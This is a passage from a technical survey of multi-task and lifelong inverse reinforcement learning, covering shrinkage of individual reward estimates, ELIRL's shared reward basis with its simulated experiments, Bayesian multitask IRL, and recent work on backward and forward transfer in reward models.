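With three people the error is 1.0, so pooling gains nothing. The error falls to 0.44 with ten people, 0.33 with eighteen and 0.22 with a hundred, and most of the improvement comes from the first few dozen. Each new person also improves the learner's estimates of m and τ, which improves the rewards it has already learned for others. This is a form of backward transfer.

Pooling can reduce total error even if weights do not follow a normal distribution. Efron describes a theorem of James and Stein which shows that, with at least four people and normally distributed errors of equal, known size, the estimator that shrinks towards the group average has a lower expected total error than separate estimates, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee does not apply to each person individually. Efron and Morris show that an individual's expected error can be as much as about k/4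 times what it would be without pooling. Learning the spread keeps this harm finite, because someone very unusual raises the estimate of τ² and so weakens the pull on everybody. The rest of the group then benefits less from pooling.

Raj (2026) applied the same formula in *PEBS* to 1,394 chatbot users who had rated answers from 0 to 100. A single reward model scored each answer, and Raj fitted a slope and an offset to translate that score into each person's use of the scale. Compared with one translation for everyone, separate translations reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 points to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.3. The slopes are almost always positive, so the translations almost never change which of two answers ranks higher. They correct for people who rate generously or harshly, which is a smaller problem than learning that someone's preferences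 are the opposite of the majority's.

### Heavier tails and limits on shrinkage

A learner could reduce its error for unusual people by assuming a larger spread than it finds. If τ is 1 instead of 0.5, w after four demonstrations rises to 0.5 and the error for the person at −1 falls from 2.60 to 1.25, but the average error rises from 0.20 to 0.31. Pericchi and Pérez (2025) object to this remedy in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* because it weakens the pull on everybody in equal proportion. The remedy also sets no limit on the harm, and someone at −3 would still have an error of 4.25.

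One proposal is a prior with heavier tails, which treats extreme values as less surprising than a normal distribution does. Under a normal prior, the pull toward the group mean grows in proportion to the distance between that mean and a person's own estimate. Under a double-exponential prior, the pull levels off. Under a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, it eventually weakens as the distance grows, so the learner largely disregards the group when it conflicts with the person's own data.

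These priors still need enough data. Suppose the person whose true value is −1 also has an estimate of exactly −1 from their own demonstrations, and the three priors have the same quartiles. After sixteen demonstrations, the normal prior gives 0, the double-exponential about −0.5 and the Cauchy about −0.7. After four, they give +0.6, +0.4 and +0.25, all with the wrong sign. With only four demonstrations, about 3.7% of people in a normally distributed population would have an estimate of −1 or lower from their own data, nearly all of them by chance. We can't distinguish these people from someone who really wants glasses kept out of the top rack, whichever prior we use.

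In the baseball data, the Cauchy prior raised Clemente's prediction from 0.290 to 0.314 and reduced the total squared error by 5%. It also gave more weight to Thurman Munson's poor start, lowering his prediction from 0.245 to 0.238, although he went on to hit 0.316. One season of 18 players is little evidence for preferring one prior to another, but it does show that the same change of prior can improve one player's prediction and worsen another's.

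Another option is to limit how far pooling can move an estimate. Efron and Morris introduced "limited translation" rules for this, which compromise between the fully pooled estimate and the person's own. For the baseball players, one version stopped the estimate from moving more than 0.68 standard errors. This lowered the largest possible expected error for an individual from 4.60 to 1.52, where 1 is the error without pooling, and kept 80% of pooling's overall reduction in error. Clemente's prediction became 0.351, very close to the truth. Munson's, already the worst in the group, fell to 0.218 and became less accurate.

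Applying the same limit to the worked example, with m and τ known, gives the person at −1 an expected estimate of −0.37 after four demonstrations. Their error falls from 2.60 to 1.23, but the average error doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40. For this person, assuming a larger τ would give almost the same protection with a smaller increase in average error. The advantage of the limit is that no person's error, however unusual they are, can exceed 1.46, which is v plus the square of the limit.

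*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, by Duan and Wang (2022), extends this idea to models with many weights. The usual penalty squares the distance between a person's weights and the group's, so its pull grows with distance. Duan and Wang leave the distance unsquared, which makes the pull constant. People close to the group get exactly the group's weights, while the weights of people far from it move by a limited amount. When each person has a single weight, the method also limits how far anyone can shift the group centre, which protects everyone else from a few corrupted data sets.

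The learner can set the penalty without knowing how similar people are. Duan and Wang proved that everyone's error then stays within a constant factor of the usual guarantee for separate learning, given enough data and some regularity conditions. That still allows some harm, and the constant may be large. Their bound on the average error depends on how similar people really are, and they note that researchers cannot usefully calculate it from the data.

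### A personal term outside the basis

None of these changes to the prior helps if the learner applies them only to the coefficients of a basis that is too small. The missing preference needs a term of its own:

θᵢ = L sᵢ + uᵢ

Here L sᵢ is the part that the shared basis can express, and uᵢ can put weight on any feature. The learner shrinks uᵢ towards zero, so it departs from the basis only when a person's demonstrations justify it. For the owner who wants both speed and quiet, a prior variance of 0.25 on each element of uᵢ gives expected weights on the two missing features of 0.2 after four demonstrations, 0.5 after sixteen and 0.86 after a hundred. The error, which was permanent without uᵢ, now shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

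The personal term must be able to move a user's reward outside the span of the shared basis. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also gives each user a personal deviation from the population, but the deviation changes only the user's coefficients, so the reward stays within that span.

Duan and Wang tested personal terms on recordings from 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone at the waist. For each volunteer, a model had to distinguish sitting from five other activities. Separate models misclassified 1.95% of the test data.

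| What volunteers share | Errors without a personal term | Errors with a personal term |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.48% | 1.12% |
| One model per cluster of volunteers | 2.15% | 0.84% |
| A basis with individual coefficients | 1.30% | 0.80% |

The basis alone beat separate models, and adding the personal term removed more than a third of its remaining errors. Complete pooling was the worst method without a personal term, but it also beat separate models once it had one. However, this was a classification problem rather than reward learning, and each volunteer supplied at least 225 labelled training examples. Four demonstrations from each person would provide much less data for fitting a personal term. The personal term also brings back the ambiguity between common and specific parts, so the size of the penalty partly determines which preferences the learner treats as personal.

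### Why a good average is not enough

The average error of 0.20 in the worked example can come from two different populations. In one, weights follow a normal distribution, and only about one person in 32,000 has a weight of −1 or lower. In the other, one person in 17 has a weight of −1 and the other sixteen have 1.125. Both populations have mean 1 and variance 0.25, so the learner uses the same w and gets the same average error. But in the second, sixteen people in 17 have an error of 0.05 and the seventeenth has 2.60. Estimating τ correctly does not distinguish the two populations, because τ is the same in both.

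Counting how many people benefit is more informative. In Raj's data, shrinkage predicted ratings better than separate fitting for 77.3% of users. Pooling may not harm all of the remaining 22.7%, because the better estimate can predict worse by chance when there are few held-out ratings. The percentage also doesn't show how much people lose, or whether the losses are small and widespread or concentrated on a few people with unusual tastes.

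Adding personal information to a model can hide losses in the same way. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) gives a constructed example in which using age and sex reduces a classifier's errors from 50 to 24, but makes its predictions less accurate for young women and no better for older men. The classifier gives each group its own adjustment but otherwise uses the same linear rule for everyone, and that rule does not suit every group.

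The obvious check is to compare errors separately for each person or group, but small groups may not have enough data. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) derived a lower limit on how often any test for such effects reaches the wrong conclusion. The limit depends on the sizes of the groups, the number of personal attributes and the size of the effect. Applying it to real data sets, they found cases in which no test could reliably establish whether personalisation had helped every group.

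## Simulated task sequences: learning a shared reward basis

A household robot has to build a reward basis from its first few chores and keep correcting it as more chores arrive. Mendez and colleagues presented an algorithm for this, Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL), at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. ELIRL learns tasks one at a time, and each new task can change the rewards learned for earlier ones without new demonstrations of those earlier tasks.

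### From one joint problem to small updates

ELIRL gives task t the weights θₜ = L sₜ. The columns of L are k basis rewards, and sₜ is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. With unlimited time, the learner would choose L and all the coefficients together to minimise

(1/N) Σₜ [ −(1/nₜ) Σⱼ log P(ζⱼ | L sₜ) + μ‖sₜ‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²

Here N is the number of tasks so far, nₜ is the number of demonstrations of task t, and ζⱼ is one of them. The log-probability comes from the maximum-entropy model and is high when the reward L sₜ explains the demonstrations well. The sparsity penalty μ‖sₜ‖₁ discourages using many basis rewards for one task, and the penalty λ keeps the entries of L small.

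Minimising this objective takes a lot of computation. Every change to L alters the reward of every task, and to evaluate an altered reward the learner has to work out how someone with that reward would behave. With a hundred tasks, it would have to do this a hundred times for each small change to L.

ELIRL instead solves each task's IRL problem once, on its own. This gives single-task weights α. Near α, the first term of the objective has roughly the shape of a bowl:

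(α − Ls)ᵀ H (α − Ls)

There is no linear term because α minimizes the loss. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from α in each direction. For the maximum-entropy model, H is the covariance of the feature totals across trajectories. The learner estimates it by sampling trajectories from the policy corresponding to α.

H determines how much each feature's weight depends on the task's own demonstrations and how much on the basis. If a feature's total varies a lot between trajectories, changing its weight would visibly change the predicted behaviour, so its entry in H is large and Ls has to stay close to α. Under a careful policy that almost never breaks a glass, the breakage total hardly varies, so its entry in H is near zero and the weight on breakage comes almost entirely from the basis. If the robot has learned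 from another chore how bad a broken glass is, it can use that here. But an error in the basis can carry over in the same way, and the demonstrations will do little to correct it.

For each new task, the learner

1. fits α to the new demonstrations alone;
2. samples trajectories from the policy for α and computes H;
3. holds L fixed and finds the s that minimises (α − Ls)ᵀ H (α − Ls) + μ‖s‖₁;
4. holds all the coefficients fixed and updates L.

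The third step is a standard regression problem called the LASSO. In the fourth, the objective is quadratic in L, so the solution has a closed form. With one basis reward and a diagonal H, the entry of L for feature j is

Lⱼ = Σₜ Hⱼₜ sₜ αⱼₜ / (Σₜ Hⱼₜ sₜ² + Nλ)

The learner only has to add each new task's terms to two running sums.

These alternating updates come from ELLA, which Ruvolo and Eaton devised in 2013 for supervised learning. *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance* (2017) describes it alongside a version for reinforcement learning. Mendez and colleagues replaced ELLA's loss with the maximum-entropy loss. Their algorithm keeps ELLA's guarantee of converging to a local optimum of the approximate objective as tasks accumulate. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the approximation, which is best near α and therefore worst for the tasks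 whose rewards change most through sharing.

### Refitting an old task

Take a chore with two features, racked plates and quiet. Its demonstrations give α = (2, 1) and H = diag(4, 1), so they determine the weight on plates more firmly than the weight on quiet. The basis has a single member, L = (1, 1), and the penalty μ is 1. The learner minimises

4(2 − s)² + (1 − s)² + |s|

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10s = 17, so s = 1.7. Without the penalty, s would be 1.8, the average of 2 and 1 with four times as much weight on the 2. The reward for this chore is therefore (1.7, 1.7), which overvalues quiet because the basis can only express equal weights.

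Later chores also put about twice as much weight on plates as on quiet, which changes L to (1, 0.5). The reward for the first chore is still the product Ls, so it changes at once to (1.7, 0.85), even with s frozen at 1.7. If the learner also repeats the LASSO step with the new L, s rises to about 1.88 and the reward to about (1.88, 0.94). This takes no new demonstrations, since α and H already summarise the old ones.

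A frozen s can also do harm. Suppose the later chores had changed L to (0.6, 0.3), which is the same basis reward on a smaller scale. Because of the remixing ambiguity, this change is harmless if the coefficients grow to match, but a frozen coefficient cannot grow. The table gives the results if the true weights are (2, 1).

| Basis L | Coefficient s | Reward for the first chore | Squared error |
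|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), at first | 1.7 | (1.7, 1.7) | 0.58 |
| (1, 0.5), s frozen | 1.7 | (1.7, 0.85) | 0.11 |
| (1, 0.5), s refitted | 1.88 | (1.88, 0.94) | 0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.3), s frozen | 1.7 | (1.02, 0.51) | 1.20 |
| (0.6, 0.3), s refitted | 3.01 | (1.80, 0.90) | 0.05 |

With the smaller basis, freezing s doubles the original error, although the basis now has the right proportions. Refitting removes most of the error.

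Backward transfer is positive in every row where the error falls below 0.58. Even so, the learner would have done better without a basis in this example, because α was exactly right. The basis helps when α is wrong in a component that the demonstrations barely reveal. For example, if the noise level hardly varied, α might be (2, 3) with H = diag(4, 0.1). With L = (1, 0.5), the learner would then estimate (1.90, 0.95), reducing the squared error from 4 to 0.01.

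A drawback of the objective is that it averages over each task's demonstrations, so H does not grow with their number. In the first calculation, the penalty reduces s by 0.1 whether α is estimated from four demonstrations or four hundred. Under a hierarchical prior, by contrast, the group's influence on a person's estimate shrinks as that person provides more evidence. ELIRL also has no person-specific term for preferences outside the basis.

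### The cost of each task

Adding a task requires one run of single-task IRL, the sampling for H, and an update of L that takes on the order of k²d³ operations for d features. None of this depends on the number of earlier tasks. Because of the d³ factor, *Representation as a Service* (2014) calls ELLA inefficient for high-dimensional data. Memory grows with the number of tasks if the learner must be able to refit old ones, since it has to keep an α and an H for each. With 217 features, each H has about 47,000 entries.

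Mendez and colleagues measured the average learning time per task in Objectworld and Highway, the two simulated environments used in their main experiments. They compared ELIRL with maximum-entropy IRL run on each task separately, and with a single-task method based on Gaussian processes, which can represent non-linear rewards.

| Seconds per task | Objectworld | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
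| ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| ELIRL with refitting | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Gaussian-process IRL | 1,008 | 392 |

Refitting adds about a hundredth of a second. The Gaussian-process method takes 59 times as long as ELIRL in Objectworld and 18 times as long in Highway.

### Objectworld and Highway

Objectworld is a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects in random places. Each object has one of five outer colours and one of two inner colours. In each task, two to four of the outer colours affect the reward, and an object of one of these colours adds a fixed reward, between −10 and 5, to the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. The inner colours are distractors. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. The 217 features record how far the agent is from the nearest object of each colour. Mendez and colleagues generated 100 such tasks and gave the learner 32 demonstrations of each.

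Highway has 100 simulated drivers on a three-lane road with four possible speeds. Each driver has a favourite lane (left or right) and a favourite speed (the second or the fourth), and the strength of each preference is a random number between 0 and 5. The 71 features cover the current lane, the current speed and the distances to nearby cars. Each driver gives 256 demonstrations. In both environments a demonstration lasts 16 steps, and an action has a random outcome 30% of the time.

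To test the basis, Mendez and colleagues trained L on between 10 and 100 tasks and evaluated the rewards for all 100, including those not used to train L. They scored the rewards in new layouts and repeated the experiment with 20 random task orders. The reward error is the distance between the learned and true rewards after putting both on a common scale. The value error is the return lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

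Both errors fell as more tasks went into the basis. ELIRL became more accurate than its own single-task base learner only after it had been trained on enough tasks, which fits the previous section's calculation for small groups, where pooling three people gained nothing. With refitting, ELIRL also overtook the Gaussian-process method. Mendez and colleagues show the errors only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

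The experiments did not measure how many demonstrations sharing saves. Every learner received the same 32 or 256 per task, and ELIRL was more accurate with the same data. It could probably match the base learner with fewer demonstrations. The base learner also had no penalty on its weights. With 217 features and 32 demonstrations, some penalty would probably have helped it, so part of ELIRL's advantage may come from restricting the reward rather than from what other tasks contributed. The Gaussian-process method is a better check on this, and ELIRL needed refitting to beat it.

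In a smaller experiment with only five demonstrations per task, Mendez and colleagues compared ELIRL with an existing multi-task method that sorts demonstrations into clusters and fits a reward to each cluster. That method could not finish the full Objectworld in a reasonable time, so they shrank the grid to 8 by 8, reduced the outer colours to three and fixed the objects in place. Across 30 tasks, ELIRL was more accurate and took 1.1 seconds per task, compared with 1,239 for the clustering method.

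The learned basis rewards were only partly interpretable, because the sparsity penalty did not fully separate the colours. Ideally, each column of L would describe the area around objects of one colour. Mendez and colleagues show one column that responded to orange alone, another that responded to green and yellow, and a third that responded to green, blue and yellow.

### Whether later tasks improved earlier rewards

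Mendez and colleagues measured the reward error on each task when the learner first saw it and again after all 100 tasks, then averaged the change by the task's position in the order. The error generally fell in both environments. This improvement on earlier tasks, called backward transfer, happened without retraining on the old demonstrations.

With frozen coefficients, performance on some of the earliest tasks got worse, probably because of how L was initialized. The learner filled the initial columns of L with the single-task weights of the first k tasks, so each of those tasks started with its own single-task estimate as its reward. L then changed while their coefficients stayed the same, as in the example with the shrunken basis. Refitting the coefficients reduced these losses and considerably increased the gains on other tasks.

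The gains depend on a task's position in the sequence for a reason that isn't specific to IRL. *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* (2020) points out that in a sequence without repeats, everything the first task gains from sharing is backward transfer, and everything the last task gains is forward transfer. An early task also starts from a poor basis. If that basis made its reward worse than separate learning would have, later improvement may only make up for that loss. The overall comparison suggests that sharing did more than this, since the average reward after 100 tasks was better than the average from separate learning. But these are averages over many tasks and orders, and Mendez and colleagues do not count how many individual tasks ended up worse than with separate learning.

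### Different features and continuous spaces

A basis can only connect tasks that have the same features, since each column of L assigns a weight to every one of them. To share across different feature sets, Mendez and colleagues added a matrix for each group of tasks that translates the common basis into the group's own features:

θₜ = Ψ_g L sₜ

They tested this on 40 versions of Objectworld, with grids from 5 to 24 cells wide and either three or five outer colours. Each version had ten tasks, with 16 demonstrations per task. Sharing across versions gave more accurate rewards than sharing only among the ten tasks within each version. Refitting mattered here because tasks with a different feature set can change L a lot. The versions are still the same game in different sizes, so they are much more alike than loading a dishwasher and driving a car.

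ELIRL can use any base learner that supplies an α and an H. For a continuous plane with scattered objects, Mendez and colleagues used a maximum-entropy method that assumes only that demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not improve them. ELIRL did better than this method alone once it had seen enough of the 50 tasks.

### How far these simulations reach

The conditions favoured a shared basis. Every Highway reward is the sum of one lane preference and one speed preference, so four basis rewards can express all 100 drivers' rewards exactly, and five colour fields do much the same for Objectworld. A shared basis does lasting harm when one demonstrator cares about something nobody else does, and no driver here did. Mendez and colleagues also chose the number of basis rewards using their knowledge of how they had built the tasks. A conference reviewer asked what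 the number was and how anyone should choose it in a new domain, and there is no obvious way to choose it for real chores.

The demonstrators were programs that followed the optimal policy for the true reward. Another reviewer asked for tests with people and doubted that the method would suit robots taught by ordinary users, because it used 32 or 256 demonstrations per task and needed dozens of tasks before the basis settled. The total across 100 tasks is 3,200 demonstrations in Objectworld and 25,600 in Highway. This is a strong objection to the household example, although the test with five demonstrations shows that ELIRL can at least run with fewer.

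The same reviewer asked what happens when dropping an object is bad in one task, such as carrying a tray, and good in another, such as clearing up rubbish. The method can represent this because coefficients can be negative, and Objectworld includes colours that are good in some tasks and bad in others. It works if one basis reward covers only dropping. If that basis reward also covers noise, reversing its sign reverses the reward for noise as well. And if a single task involves both a tray and a bin, no coefficient can make dropping from the tray bad and dropping into the bin good unless the features distinguish the two.

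A third reviewer noted that the learner must know the environment's dynamics, because it has to compute a policy before it can estimate H. The reviewers also regarded ELIRL as a fairly direct combination of ELLA and maximum-entropy IRL. This makes ELIRL less novel but does not weaken its results, and it may be a reason to trust them, since ELLA had already worked in supervised learning.

### Learning a basis from all tasks at once

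Recent work by Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives newer evidence on shared bases, though it learns from all the tasks in one batch. The setting is many people with different rewards in the same environment, and the basis describes their behaviour instead of their rewards. For person i, the log-odds of choosing action a over a reference action a₀ in state s are

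log [πᵢ(a|s) / πᵢ(a₀|s)] = Wᵢ·Φ(s, a)

where Φ contains k functions that everyone shares and Wᵢ contains the person's own coefficients. Rewards follow from log-probabilities by the formula of Cao and colleagues, once some assumption fixes each state's average reward. The learner converts the k shared functions into basis rewards and then combines them for each person. This takes k expensive calculations, however many people there are. The shortcut omits one correction for each person, and Tran and colleagues found that leaving it out had little or no effect on accuracy.

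People tend to stay where their preferences take them, so one person's recordings provide no information about most other states. A shared basis can fill these gaps using data from people who did visit those states, but only if the visitors to each state differ from one another in all the ways that the basis describes. If the only people in the kitchen at night are those who value quiet, their behaviour there won't reveal how someone who values speed would act. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the people who contributed most to one direction of variation. The error grew mainly in that direction, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without regard to direction.

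The experiments tested the method in a driving simulation, a four-room maze and a simulated recommender system whose users tire of topics. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person never visited but others did. Each of the 128 people had 500 recorded decisions, about as many as 32 Objectworld demonstrations contain.

| | Driving | Maze | Recommender |
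|---|---|---|---|
| Shared basis | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate learning | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters of people | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

A single reward fitted to everyone performed poorly throughout. Learning a separate reward for each person nearly matched the shared basis in the driving simulation when each person supplied 10,000 decisions, but not in the other two environments. Stopping the recommender from offering people their favourite genre pushed them into unfamiliar states. Separate learning lost about 17 percentage points of return for every additional tenth of the time that people spent in such states, while the shared basis showed no clear loss. Computing time grew by a factor of about 1.8 as the number of people rose from 8 to 128.

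These results agree with ELIRL's main finding that a shared basis improves learned rewards when individual data are scarce. They also have the same weakness, because Tran and colleagues built the rewards from four hidden preferences and tested no real behaviour. A basis for behaviour also differs somewhat from a basis for rewards. Tran and colleagues note that the relation between the two is non-linear, so rewards with four parts can lead to behaviour that needs more than four. Since the experiments did not present tasks in sequence, they cannot show whether data from later people improve the rewards learned for earlier ones.

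### Later work on continual reward learning

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports forward transfer more than backward transfer, and little of it isolates the reward.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from physical robots, in a forward-transfer experiment. A robot arm learned a reward from camera recordings of a task while practising it, then started on a related task with everything it had learned. After learning to push a block one way, it needed 60 episodes to reach its best success rate, 90%, at pushing the block the other way. Starting from scratch, it needed 140 episodes to reach 88%. For picking up and placing an object, the best success rates were 94% with transfer and 53% without.

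Those figures come from the best version saved during each training run, with three runs per condition. At the end of training, success in the second pushing task was 64% with transfer and 80% without, and the two were nearly equal for picking and placing. The robot also carried over its model of how objects move, so the faster start cannot be attributed to the reward alone. When Han and colleagues removed the component that plans ahead, they found negative transfer in pushing, where success was 14% with transfer and 53% from scratch.

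Transfer depends heavily on how related the tasks are. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies policies with known rewards, reports mostly negative forward transfer across a sequence of robot-manipulation tasks but mostly positive transfer across variants of a video game.

The clearest recent test of backward transfer in a reward model uses preferences rather than demonstrations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger whose developers trained four successive reward models, each on all the human comparisons between answers collected so far. Later data could therefore improve predictions for the earliest batch. Accuracy on that batch rose from 72.5% to 74.2% for fixed conversations and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. *CharacterFlywheel* calls this limited backward transfer and suggests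 that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. Accuracy on the next batch, before the model had trained on it, was only 50% to 62%, a weak result on the stricter test of forward transfer. The earlier data may still have made the new batch easier to learn.

When a model is trained on a new objective without the old data, its performance on the earlier objective often declines. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained language models on one kind of preference and then another. After a model had learned to prefer harmless answers, training on helpfulness reduced the average margin by which it favoured the harmless answer from 0.925 to 0.707. Other pairs of objectives were stable or showed some positive transfer.

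Much of the field therefore concentrates on preventing forgetting. *LifeAlign* (2025) stores compressed memories of earlier preferences, and *FLoRA* (2025) restricts how much new preferences can change a robot's reward model. *HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for generated images, removes the part of each update that would interfere with what it learned before. Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, learn rewards from expert videos over a series of robot tasks, but the terms that guard against forgetting protect the policy, not the reward model. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022), which presents FLAIR, a lifelong IRL method for robots, lists forgetting as a risk for the rewards FLAIR learns. But a method that stops new tasks from changing old rewards also stops them from improving those rewards.

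ELIRL can permit changes because it checks them against α and H, its summary of the old task's demonstrations. Without such a check, revision is risky even among related tasks. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) studied models that keep a small set of learned inputs for each task. Updating an old task's inputs with a new task's data gave negligible or negative backward transfer, even for related pairs. By contrast, *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) found that errors on an earlier task kept falling after training had moved on to a new one. Its tasks combined a common set of parts, and the effect appeared when each task had received less training than usual. ELIRL's simulations also combined common parts with imperfect early estimates, but real chores or people may not share parts so neatly.

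Backward transfer is also desirable only if the old reward still reflects what people want. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, notes that the target of alignment shifts as ideas of good behaviour change. ELIRL treats every task's reward as fixed. If the owner of the household robot decides after a year that glasses belong in the bottom rack, refitting the old coefficients will keep pulling the reward towards demonstrations that no longer apply.

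## Simulated populations: learning a common prior over rewards

The shrinkage formula directly gives the best estimate under a hierarchical prior if each person has a single weight and the errors are normal. There is no such formula for behaviour over many steps. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) set out the full problem for several tasks or people and approached it by random sampling. Gleave and Habryka later replaced the sampling with a simple penalty.

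### A distribution over populations

The main model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describes how demonstrations come about:

1. A hyperprior η generates a population ψ, which is itself a distribution over reward functions.
2. Each task or person i gets a reward rᵢ from ψ.
3. Each also gets a number cᵢ, from a Gamma distribution, which sets how consistently they choose better actions.
4. In state s, the person takes action a with the softmax probability

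π(a|s) = exp(cᵢ Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(cᵢ Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. If one action is worth 0.5 more than another, someone with c = 2 chooses it at odds of 2.7 to 1, and someone with c = 8 at odds of 55 to 1.

Rewards in this model are non-negative shares that add up to one across all the states. Without this fixed total, doubling every reward and halving c would leave behaviour unchanged, so the learner could not distinguish strong preferences from consistent choices. The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over such shares and has one parameter per state. With three states, the parameters (20, 10, 10) and (2, 1, 1) both give average shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. But the standard deviation of the first state's share is 0.08 in the first population and 0.22 in the second, so people in the first population are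 much more alike. The learner has to infer the parameters from the demonstrations.

The baseball calculation used a single estimate of the spread between players as if it were the true value, an approach called empirical Bayes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead keep a distribution over possible populations. Data from three people may fit both a population of near-identical people and a varied one, and this uncertainty carries over into the estimate of each person's reward.

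Because every person has their own c, the model also allows for differences in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a rival approach that attributes all differences between demonstrators to skill. These methods assume one reward for everyone and estimate how expert each demonstrator is, so that reliable demonstrators have more influence. If someone puts glasses in the bottom rack on purpose, such a method will treat the choice as a mistake by someone who shares the majority's preference.

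### Why joint samples become expensive

The simplest algorithm for this model is a Monte Carlo method. It draws a population from η, then a reward and a c for every task. For each task it computes the softmax policy and the probability pᵢ that this policy would produce the recorded demonstration. The weight of the whole sample is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

for M tasks. After K samples, the learner divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, and its estimate of rᵢ is the weighted average of the K rewards drawn for task i. Tasks inform one another through these weights. A population that tends to produce rewards fitting the other tasks gets more weight, and so do the rewards for task i that came from it.

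The product causes the difficulty. Suppose one random reward in ten explains a given task's demonstration well. With one task, a tenth of the samples are useful. With three tasks, a sample has to explain all three demonstrations, so only one in a thousand is useful, and with 20 tasks only one in 10²⁰ is. A sample with an excellent reward for loading the dishwasher and a terrible one for setting the table gets almost no weight, so the learner loses the good reward along with the bad one. In practice, one sample ends up with nearly all the weight, so the average is effectively that one sample.

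Longer demonstrations make this worse. If a mediocre reward makes each recorded action 20% less probable than a good reward does, its weight after 50 steps is about 70,000 times smaller. The learner must also solve M planning problems for every sample to get the Q\* values.

Some of this computation is avoidable. Once the population is fixed, the tasks are independent, so a learner could try many rewards for each task separately, average their probabilities, and multiply the averages across tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead suggest samplers that change the current guess a little at a time and tend to keep changes that improve the fit. In their first test, one long chain of such changes did slightly better than independent draws. Gleave and Habryka still consider inference in this model intractable even for moderately sized problems.

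Recent methods have made Bayesian IRL faster for a single reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a scalable method that tracks uncertainty in both the Q\* values and the reward. Learning the population's common prior over rewards as well is a further step.

### A prior on how good the behaviour is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the softmax formula awkward to justify, and their second model does not use it. The learner first infers which policies could have produced the demonstration, without considering rewards. It then calculates how much each policy would lose under each candidate reward, compared with the best policy for that reward. The prior is a distribution over this loss, so the researcher only has to specify how close to optimal people usually are.

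Suppose the learner has sampled one policy, whose losses under three candidate rewards are 0, 0.5 and 2. Let the prior probability that someone's loss exceeds ε be e^(−ε).

| Assumed limit on the loss | Prior probability | Rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 39% | first |
| 0.5 to 2 | 47% | first and second |
| above 2 | 14% | all three |

If the learner divides each row's probability equally among the rewards in that row, the three rewards get 67%, 28% and 5%. It repeats this for many sampled policies and averages the results.

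The error from using K sampled policies has a limit. For a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function (the expected return from each state) is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95, values can be as large as 20. The limit on the sampling error is 6.1 for 100 samples and 0.70 for 10,000. Sampling error is the difference from the answer that unlimited samples would give under the same assumptions. The limit does not include error caused by wrong assumptions, which more samples would not reduce.

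Unlike the softmax model, this model cannot rule out a nearly constant reward. Such a reward stays among the most probable unless the prior over candidates excludes it.

The optimality model also avoids multiplying weights across tasks, because it samples each task's policies from that task's own demonstration. But the published algorithm draws populations from the hyperprior and never reweights them by how well they fit the other tasks, so it passes little information between tasks. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also infers policies first and rewards second, using demonstrations from several groups of interacting agents.

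### The chain and the random environments

The chain task is a short row of states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf varied the rewards between tasks and compared the softmax model with an imitator, which copies the demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward. They always used ten demonstrations in total, split between one, two, five or ten tasks. The softmax model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. Some of that growth may not come from sharing, because the imitator had ten demonstrations of the task when there was only one task, but one demonstration per task when there were ten. A comparison with a model that learns each task's reward separately would have settled this.

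In a single chain task with plenty of data, the optimality model consistently beat the imitator, while the simple sampler for the softmax model converged slowly. The slow convergence fits the calculation for long demonstrations, in which hardly any random reward gets an appreciable weight.

The second test used randomly generated environments. Each task had one demonstration of 50 steps, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared the hierarchical model with several earlier methods, including their own "flat" model, which assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward. With 20 tasks, even the flat model found policies that outperformed the demonstrator, whose softmax choices included mistakes. The hierarchical model clearly outperformed the flat model. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model's results improved, while the flat model's slowly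 got worse.

The single-weight calculation shows why extra data can hurt a method that pools completely. If M people each give the same amount of data, fitting one weight to everyone has an average squared error of

v/M + τ²(M − 1)/M

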